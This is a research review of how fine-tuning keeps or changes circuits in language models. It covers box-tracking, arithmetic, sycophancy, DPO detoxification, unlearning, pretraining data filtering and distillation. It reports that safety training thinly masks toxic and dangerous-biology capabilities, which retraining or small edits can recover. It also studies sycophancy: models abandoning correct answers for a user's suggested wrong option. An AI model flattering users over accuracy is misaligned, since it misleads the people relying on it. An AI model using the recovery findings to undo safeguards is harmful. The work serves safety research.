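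Palit and colleagues have more direct evidence from OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned it on new facts, its recall of old ones collapsed. Subtracting the largest direction of change from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, whereas subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Like the pruning test, this shows that a simple change can hide knowledge that is still there. The edit also made the model worse at recalling the new facts, and it did not repair the slow erosion of some old ones.

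*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that high learning rates in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could improve performance on the new task but substantially reduced earlier abilities. This fits the limits that Jain and colleagues found, but a lower score alone cannot show whether a circuit is damaged or masked. Palit and colleagues found that a higher learning rate also deepened the temporary collapse in a small transformer.

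Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning a pretrained language model creates new circuits. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning only strengthened existing mechanisms, while *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that new circuits emerged, mainly through changed connections. The second study deliberately used tasks on which the pretrained models had much to learn, so the results may differ because only some of the models already had a strongly relevant capability.

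## Language-model circuits that fine-tuning keeps and adjusts

Jain and colleagues knew which circuit their small transformers started with because they had built it. In a language model with billions of parameters, researchers have to find the circuit before fine-tuning and look for it again afterwards. In the main cases studied so far, most of the same components do the task before and after. Fine-tuning changes how these components connect, how strongly they affect the answer and in which formats they act. The evidence for this is weaker when the pretrained model could hardly do the task. All of this evidence depends on how researchers decide which components belong to a circuit.

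### Tracking which object is in which box

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), one of the first detailed comparisons, used a simple reading test on Llama-7B, an open language model from 2023. Each prompt listed seven boxes and their contents, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

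They also tested three fine-tuned versions of the model. Vicuna, trained on users' conversations with a chatbot, scored 67%. Two versions trained on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one by updating all the weights, both scored 82%, although their training had nothing to do with boxes.

By patching one path through the network at a time, Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that do the task. Accuracy stayed at 66% when they replaced every other head's output with its average. The 72 heads seem to work in four steps:

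1. At the first mention of the box in question, some heads gather information about that part of the list.
2. At the second mention, in the question itself, other heads use this information to detect where in the list the object is.
3. Heads at the last word of the prompt receive this position.
4. Further heads at the last word use the position to attend to the object, and copy it into the output.

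The first step is the least certain, because Prakash and colleagues inferred it only from what the heads attend to. They tested the other steps by patching. In one test, they saved some heads' activity from a prompt with a question about the third box in its list. They then inserted that activity while the model processed a list of different boxes and objects, with a question about the first box. The answer shifted to the third object in the new list, so these heads carry the object's position, not its name or its box's label.

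The same 72 heads also accounted for most of the fine-tuned models' performance. By themselves, they scored 65% in Vicuna and 72% to 73% in the two arithmetic models, or 88% to 97% of the full models' scores. Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% at most. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in the arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. The added heads had the same functions as the original ones.

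To locate the improvement, they ran the same prompt through Llama-7B and an arithmetic model, then copied the outputs of particular heads from the arithmetic model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads in step 4 raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic model, and copying those in step 3 also helped substantially.

The result for step 4 is weaker evidence than it looks because the output of those heads already contains the answer, so copying it would transfer an improvement made at any earlier step. The result for step 3 is more informative because Llama-7B's own heads had to use the copied position to find the object. They did so without further training, which means that the two models represent position similarly. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models. They did not explain why training on arithmetic should improve this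 circuit.

### When the pretrained model does the task badly

A model that scores 66% already has a working circuit to improve. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* studied arithmetic and other mathematical tasks on which the model had more to learn. Fine-tuning all the weights of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, raised its accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences.

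The researchers estimated how much each connection between two components affected the answer. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching every connection without running a separate experiment for each. The 5% of connections with the largest estimated effects counted as the circuit. The researchers repeated this at ten points during fine-tuning and calculated:

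change rate = average number of changes between one checkpoint and the next ÷ number in the original circuit

Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The pattern was similar with full fine-tuning and three methods that train few parameters, and in models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The largest model had the highest change rates.

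Part of the gap between connections and components may come from how they are counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as it keeps one important connection, so it can lose nine connections out of ten and still count as unchanged. A training experiment gives better evidence that the changed connections matter. The researchers started again from the pretrained model and gave a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on the additions and subtractions up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the higher rank. Choosing the most-changed layers also worked better than choosing random ones on the other tasks, sometimes by less than a point.

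The paper contrasts its results with those of Prakash and colleagues, who counted attention heads rather than connections. Both could be right if fine-tuning mostly keeps the components and rearranges the connections between them. This would resemble Anderson's account of the brain, in which a circuit can gain a new use by forming new connections, with little change inside the circuit itself.

If the connections change this much, an analysis of the pretrained model may be a poor guide to the fine-tuned one. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, tried to predict which parts of a model will matter after fine-tuning. They first did a very short trial run, with 1% of the training data and 1% of the usual learning rate, and then extrapolated from it:

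importance after ≈ importance before + ½ · [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights and Δθ for the small change the trial run made to them. S measures how quickly a part's importance changes as the weights change, and K is how many times further full fine-tuning goes than the trial run. Nobody knows K in advance, so the researchers averaged the results for ten values of K.

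The researchers tested the predictions by fine-tuning only the highest-ranked 20% of weights in Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning for different ways of choosing those weights.

| How the researchers chose the weights | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Importance in the pretrained model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Importance after the trial run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
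| Predicted importance after full fine-tuning | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Choosing which weights to train by their importance in the pretrained model worked no better than choosing at random for logic, and only somewhat better for arithmetic. In arithmetic, most of the improvement came from the trial run, although extrapolation helped more as the problems got harder. So much of where a model will learn a task can be predicted from a little training but not from its existing circuits. The test is indirect, because weights that are good to train are not necessarily the ones that a fully fine-tuned model would rely on.

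### Switching to a wrong answer after a misleading cue

Language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, a behavior called sycophancy. For example, a model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but switch to the wrong option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". A common explanation is that preference training teaches models to agree because human raters prefer agreement. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether training after pretraining builds the mechanism behind sycophancy.

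They used four kinds of misleading cue: a suggestion from the user, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example that gave the same question a wrong answer. They counted how often a cue made the model switch from the correct option to the cued one. They also measured susceptibility, which is how much the cue raises the probability of the wrong option:

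susceptibility = P(wrong option with the cue) − P(wrong option without it)

Susceptibility also captures shifts too small to change the answer. Fine-tuned models changed their answers on 4% to 98% of the questions they had answered correctly, depending on the model and the cue.

#### Eight heads for four kinds of cue

To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues patched one head at a time. They replaced its output at the last position of the prompt with its output on the same question without the cue, and counted how many switches this reversed. They then patched the eight most effective heads together, testing mostly on switches they had not used to select the heads. This reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Eight heads are less than 1% of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B.

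In the two models tested, heads chosen using three kinds of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches when tested on the fourth kind. The circuit is less compact in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed only 44%.

Some of the heads, which the paper calls readers, attend mainly to the letter of the cued option. Others, called writers, strongly affect the answer but attend mostly elsewhere. This suggests that the readers find the cue and the writers turn it into an answer. However, Gupta and colleagues tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. A head may also attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it, regardless of the cue.

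#### Putting the pretrained weights back

If later training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring their pretrained weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues tried this in a version of Tulu-3-8B made by supervised fine-tuning of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. They restored the weights that determine what three reader heads and three writer heads attend to and what they add to the residual stream. The model chose the cued option on 80% of the test prompts before the change and on 81% to 82% afterwards. In Gemma-2-2b, the figure fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

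Copying weights in other parts of the network can change this behaviour. When the researchers copied the fine-tuned model's first twelve layers into the pretrained model, cue-following in chat format rose from 21% to 90%. So the difference between the two models is not in the weights that Gupta and colleagues restored in the six heads. It could still be in what those heads receive, because their input comes from fine-tuned layers even after they are restored.

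Pretrained models also follow cues readily in ordinary text. Tests that use only chat format can easily miss this, because many pretrained models rarely answer correctly in that format and so have few correct answers to abandon. In chat format, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B never switched its answer on the 40 questions that both it and Meta's fine-tuned version could answer, while the fine-tuned version switched on 48% of them. In plain text, with 173 such questions, the pretrained model switched on 75% and the fine-tuned one on 58%. Fine-tuning significantly reduced switching in four of the six model pairs tested in plain text. It increased switching in OLMo-2-7B, but whether the increase was significant depended on how the researchers scored the answers.

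#### Two hundred chat examples

Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B for 50 steps on about 200 general examples of an assistant answering users, none containing a misleading cue. In chat format, the new models chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of prompts, compared with 80% for the Tulu model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. These rates are high partly because the test used questions on which Meta's fine-tuned model had already switched to the cued option.

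The researchers identified the eight Llama heads in Meta's fine-tuned model, but patching the same heads in the newly fine-tuned models reversed 54% to 73% of the switches. Two separate fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model therefore used many of the same heads, which is good evidence that the heads' role dates from pretraining. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of writing code raised cue-following to about the Tulu level, although the eight heads accounted for less of it (37% to 58%).

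Even without further training, eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised the pretrained model's rate of choosing the cued option from 22% to 69%. The dialogue had much less effect when the researchers removed the markers that show who is speaking. Of 41 test items that the model could answer with either version of the text, the cue changed its answer on 19 with the markers and none without them.

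Adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations at a single early layer was also enough. The pattern was the average difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' activations on prompts without cues. It raised the rate to 87%, compared with 18% for a random pattern of similar size. However, the altered model answered only 40% of questions correctly without a cue, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

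In these experiments, the pretrained model already followed cues in plain text. Fine-tuning it to answer questions in another format extended cue-following to that format as a side effect. Similarly, children mix up mirror-image letters such as *b* and *d* without being taught to.

As with mirror images, the inherited tendency is also useful. Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2b's attention to a user's suggestion to a tenth of its original level, which removed 75% of the wrong answers that misleading suggestions had added, but also 76% of the gain in accuracy from correct suggestions. Simply weakening the mechanism would therefore also make the model worse at using good advice.

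#### What the last training stage changes

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have published their models at several stages of training, so researchers can follow the mechanism from one stage to the next. After supervised fine-tuning, both go through preference training with DPO and then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Gupta and colleagues compared the last two stages in five models and found that susceptibility rose by 1 to 12 percentage points in 12 of 13 tests. Eleven of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests.

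The exception was the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3, where susceptibility did not change. Its published reinforcement-learning update changed the weights 45 times less than the update to the 8-billion-parameter version, so this result is weak evidence about larger models. Susceptibility also depends on the training recipe. Meta's fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was about 15 points less susceptible than the final Tulu-3-8B, although both started from the same pretrained model. This gap is larger than the difference between the last two stages in any of the 13 tests.

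To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers swapped attention patterns. An attention pattern specifies how much each position in the text draws on each earlier position. They ran the DPO version and the final version on the same prompt, then reran one of them with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the first reader head. The receiving model used its own weights for everything else. The share of the difference that the swap transferred is:

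M = (S_swapped − S_own) ÷ (S_other − S_own)

S_own is the receiving model's normal susceptibility, S_swapped is its susceptibility after the swap, and S_other is the other model's normal susceptibility. If M is 1, the receiving model has become exactly as susceptible as the other one. For cues in which the user suggests an answer, M was 0.72 to 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B and 0.61 to 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B. M was about the same in both directions, and the swap did not cause errors on questions without a cue.

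The researchers had decided in advance that the middle layers should transfer more than twice as much of the difference as any control set of layers. Tulu-3 failed this test because some random sets transferred 63% to 74%. All of those sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer head. Twenty new random sets for each model, which avoided layer 17 and the other relevant layers, always transferred less than 30%. But the researchers had noticed the role of layer 17 on the same questions, so that role needs to be confirmed on new ones. The difference was also small, at about six percentage points in a related experiment, which makes the exact value of M less reliable.

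The change between stages involves more than the reader heads. Increasing or reducing attention to the cue at these heads alone moved Tulu-3 no closer to the other version and closed just over a third of the gap in OLMo-2. The middle layers already affected cue-following before any fine-tuning. In the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, susceptibility was 5 points with attention to the cue blocked in these layers, 18 with normal attention and 23 with four times the normal attention. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened an existing route.

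#### How far the result extends

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions in English. On open-ended questions, patching the circuit reversed 16% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1% to 7% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 7%, barely more than the best random set. But when a model withdrew a correct answer after a user challenged it, patching the circuit reversed 75% of the withdrawals in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B.

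The circuit analyses cover models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the attention swaps cover only one pair of Tulu-3 models and one pair of OLMo-2 models. Gupta and colleagues list 13 criteria that they set in advance and that the results did not meet. They conclude only that later training did not build the circuit they found, since that training may still have changed these heads or other parts of the network.

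### A security model with an inherited route

Fine-tuning can also make an inherited circuit less reliable. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) studied how Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model built on Llama 3.1, classifies computer scripts as malicious or harmless. In both this model and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classification depended on a route from the same early attention head to a small group of heads in layer 12. The security model relied on a different mix of heads within that group and had learned to associate particular command names with malicious scripts.

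The security model classified ordinary scripts slightly better than Llama, with 100% accuracy compared with 95.3%. But Fetterman also rewrote malicious scripts to look different but do the same thing, and the security model missed 19 of these 153 scripts, while Llama missed none. In the failures that Fetterman examined most closely, the inherited heads still responded to the malicious content, but the feed-forward blocks reversed their effect on the answer.

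The security model was built from the same pretrained Llama model as Meta's model, not from Meta's model itself. The study did not analyse that pretrained model. The shared route probably developed in pretraining, but confirming this would require testing the pretrained model.

### What counts as the same circuit

All these comparisons assume that researchers can identify the circuit for a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this assumption on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They argue that a circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter for every example of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

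For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of the model's parts with the greatest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with large parts (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks) and once with the individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. They also compared two ways of estimating the effects, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP).

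| Measure | Method | Large components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits of large components were consistent but hardly specific to a task, and the neuron circuits were the reverse. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 large components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. These shared components may do general work that almost any task needs. If so, finding them both before and after fine-tuning would not show that the model had kept a task-specific circuit.

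The circuit that researchers find also depends on the method they use. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share, divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If the circuits are equal in size, those from the two methods share about 37% of their components, and those from EAP-IG for two tasks share about 72%. A difference between the circuits of a pretrained and a fine-tuned model is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers used the same method on both.

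The box-tracking study avoids part of this problem. Prakash and colleagues searched only among attention heads, so the widely shared feed-forward blocks could not inflate the agreement between models. They also checked what the heads do and found the same functions after fine-tuning. But random heads are a weak control, and heads that matter for an unrelated task would be a stronger one.

The study of mathematical tasks is more vulnerable to these problems because it used EAP-IG and relied on counting changes. It also found that 51 of the 100 most important connections for addition and subtraction were among the top 100 for multiplication and division. Some overlap makes sense for two kinds of arithmetic, but the overlap means many of the connections that remain after fine-tuning may not be specific to the task.

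The main doubt about the eight heads behind cue-following is whether they are specific to cues. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they may overlap with heads that select the answer's letter in any multiple-choice question. Patching such a head with its output from the prompt without a cue would carry over the correct letter, and so reverse many switches even if the head did nothing special with cues. This overlap would also help explain why the heads matter so little on open questions. The heads would still be a precursor from pretraining, but for answering multiple-choice questions in general. This objection applies less to the attention swap, because the swap changes only where the middle layers get their information, and the receiving model still computes the answer with its own weights.

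## Training a model not to say or know something

Developers also use fine-tuning to stop a model from doing something, such as insulting people or giving out dangerous biological knowledge. If fine-tuning mostly keeps existing circuits, the circuits behind the unwanted behaviour should survive too, and they mostly do for toxic text and for facts learned in pretraining. Researchers have had more success with models that never saw the material, and with new networks trained only on the outputs of a model that had stopped using it.

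### How preference training reduces toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT2-Medium less toxic. Each training pair contained a harmless and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence, and about 6,000 pairs were enough. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

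To find out how, they examined the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. The output of a block is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream, kᵢ is the pattern that neuron i responds to, and mᵢ is the neuron's activity. The neuron adds the vector vᵢ to the residual stream, which makes some words more probable and others less. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and picked out the 128 neurons whose vᵢ aligned best with the probe's direction. Many of these neurons make swear words and insults more probable.

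DPO hardly changed which patterns these neurons responded to or which words they promoted, but they became less active because their input had changed. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons had together shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons. Most of these earlier neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron's activity is slightly below zero, so a change in its vᵢ still shifts the residual stream slightly in the opposite direction.

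The toxic neurons could also still produce toxic text. When Lee and colleagues made seven of them easier to activate, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it had been before this training.

Jain and colleagues found wrappers that were local changes in later layers, but the changes made by DPO were spread across the network. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because DPO discourages large departures from a frozen copy of the model, a restraint that ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks.

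#### A dispute about the toxic neurons

The drop in toxic neurons' activity does not show how much of the improvement it caused. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT2-Medium and three larger models. In each pretrained model, they set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else.

They first did this with the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, then with every neuron that pushed the output towards toxicity less after DPO than before, which was 52% to 58% of all feed-forward neurons. Some of these neurons had added toxicity before DPO and now added less, while others had already counteracted toxicity and now did so more strongly. The table shows how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity each change reproduced, calculated from the toxicity scores.

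| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons that now add less toxicity | Those, plus all neurons that now counteract toxicity more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium | 24% | 98% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 12% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 62% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 63% | 117% |

The most toxic neurons therefore account for only a small part of the effect. Some figures in the last column exceed 100% because the experiment left out the neurons that DPO had shifted towards toxicity.

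The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues showed that making a few toxic neurons more active is enough to bring toxicity back, while Yang and colleagues showed that making them less active is not enough to remove it. Both findings can be true if a model can produce toxic words in many ways. But Yang and colleagues' later study does refute the claim that DPO works mainly by making a small set of neurons less active.

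DPO suppresses toxicity when it makes the neurons that promote it less active. Making a neuron counteract toxicity more strongly is closer to masking, because that neuron cancels what other neurons still add. By this division, DPO worked almost entirely by suppression in GPT2-Medium, but in Llama-3.1-8B most of the effect appeared only when the researchers included the counteracting neurons. The division is approximate, since the effect of one group of neurons may depend on which others the researchers have already changed.

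It also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction in the network's activity. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT2-Medium, most neurons no longer fitted neatly into one group, because a neuron could reduce one type of toxicity and increase another. They conclude that DPO leaves harmful capabilities "thinly masked", and that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back. Both studies fit the claim about masking, but the claim about disruptions is a prediction based on how widely the changes are spread.

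### Facts that unlearning leaves in the weights

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen such methods, divides them into two families. Some change the model's weights, for example by training it to predict the unwanted text badly. Others leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by filtering its reasoning or editing its activations. Only methods that change the weights could in principle remove knowledge rather than hide it, and even with these, a wrong answer after unlearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

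Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has really removed this fact, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from those it would have produced if the year had been 1949. In mathematical terms:

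I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use a retraining test like the one Zheng and colleagues ran with invented people. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest.

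Researchers tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One increased the model's error on the unwanted text, another disrupted its internal activity on that text, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. They limited each method's reduction in accuracy on other material to 5%. After retraining, the models reached at least 88% of the accuracy the original model had after the same retraining.

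This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gives 25% on a question with four options. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be about 62%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores would put the surviving share at about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge. Even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining recovered much of the knowledge about years.

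The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model randomly generated birthdays and then tried to remove them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so there was probably little left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored the birthdays more superficially than pretraining stores facts. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

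The researchers also checked that retraining can recover facts that unlearning has hidden but not removed. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half. This left the facts intact in the first half, but accuracy still fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining on other birthdays brought it back up to 83%.

Failing to recover a fact is weaker evidence, because each fact might be hidden in a different way, so that recovering some wouldn't help recover the others. Probes can also miss surviving knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on models treated with the method that disrupts internal activity, even though the knowledge can still be recovered. Their own test covers less than a probe does, because it needs independent facts and so can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

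### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents about dangerous biology. A keyword filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a small language model to check flagged documents in the final phase and removed only 5% of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

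The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. Such tests can be misleading, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that did not show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added version, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

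The study compared filtering the pretraining data with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on unwanted text. The two worked about equally well before any further training, but filtering held up better afterward. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

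Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking. The text did not teach the missing biology, so that knowledge must already have been in the weights. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 305 million tokens large in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand. They think good data would be harder to obtain, because the collection they used, with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

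They also tried adding false information about biology to the final phase of pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

#### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use knowledge in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer, because they had learned to read scientific text and draw on it even though they had never learned the facts. Circuit breaking prevented this use of the prompt, so the two methods complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack in the study.

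Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request, only abilities it has learned from all sorts of text. This would also explain why the routes to toxic text are so widely distributed in Yang and colleagues' models.

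The order of the pretraining material, as well as its content, may affect how much of a tendency remains after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models pretrained on a growing proportion of misaligned text with models pretrained on a balanced mixture. After the same kind of fine-tuning on aligned text, both groups wrote well-aligned text without special prompting. But prompts designed to draw out misaligned completions succeeded more often with the models pretrained on the balanced mixture.

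These experiments show that gaps in what a model has learned can last as long as the things it did learn, but the evidence on facts is limited to fairly small models and one subject. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original biology test, and their models were weaker than other open models of similar size. A more capable model might fill more of the gap by reasoning from general biology.

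### Copying the outputs into a new network

Filtering requires developers to find the unwanted material before pretraining. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to get a similar result after pretraining. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. The student never sees the teacher's weights, so knowledge that doesn't affect the teacher's outputs has no obvious way to reach the student.

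Their first experiment separated a model's behaviour from its underlying knowledge. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained two student models to copy the English-only model, including its poor predictions of Korean. One student started as the bilingual model and the other with random weights. Both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly.

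When the researchers then trained all the models on Korean, the student that had once been bilingual learned it much faster. The student that began with random weights learned it at about the same speed as the English-only teacher. The researchers found the same pattern in models that had learned multiplication and division and were then trained to copy a model that could only add and subtract.

Training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned something is not enough to remove that knowledge, even when the match is nearly perfect. The comparison between the two student models is unusually clean because they behaved alike at the start and differed mainly in their earlier training.

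In practice, developers won't have a teacher that never learned the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues made substitutes by applying three unlearning methods to the original models. Students that started from random weights and copied these substitutes relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the substitutes did, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The results were worse when unlearning had worked badly. In arithmetic, for example, one method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best method.

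Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old network instead of replacing it. They mixed its weights with random noise:

new weights = (1 − α) · old weights + αβ · noise

They then used distillation to repair the damage, with the undamaged network as the teacher. α sets how much of the old network remains, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, nothing changes, and when both are 1, the student starts from random weights. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more computation for the repair. The strongest version resisted relearning about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, but used 60% to 80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

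In these experiments, the more of the old network the researchers destroyed, the less of the unwanted skill survived, but the more of the wanted skills they had to rebuild. The repair was incomplete in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model pretrained on ordinary text. The model relearned dangerous knowledge more slowly, but its score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

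### Do models return to what they learned in pretraining?

One explanation for why safeguards are so fragile is that pretraining pulls the model back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* calls this elasticity and compares it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. Here the pretraining data and the alignment data are the springs, and the larger dataset is the stiffer one. When further training disturbs the model, the paper predicts that

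size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ constant

If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the disturbance should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much.

The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data and treats the model as a compressor that fits all the datasets together. Joint fitting is a questionable description of fine-tuning, in which the model sees the datasets one after another and usually doesn't return to the first. The order of the datasets and the learning rate can then matter as much as the amount of data in each.

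In the first experiment, the researchers saved three versions of a model during supervised fine-tuning and trained each version on answers written by the others. Across three models and three datasets, training a later version on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse. With Llama2-7B and one set of general instructions, for example, the losses were 0.159 and 0.202. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 and 0.1721. Every version had already had some fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that returning to an earlier version is easier than moving to a later one, but not that the model moves toward its pretrained state.

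The second experiment is closer to the claim. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive or safe examples started out better but declined faster, and the decline later levelled off. The decline was also faster at first in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* extends the idea to individual examples and argues that those furthest from the model's current predictions cause the most reversion.

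However, the second round of training directly rewarded the opposite behaviour, so a decline would be likely even without a pull from pretraining. The models with more positive training also ended up worse than the others, whereas a simple pull towards the same pretrained state should bring them closer together without reversing their order.

The Wikipedia result from O'Brien and colleagues supports the idea better in one respect, because some of the old knowledge returned even though the later training did not target it. But Wikipedia is similar to much pretraining text, so training on it may have brought back old abilities by using them.

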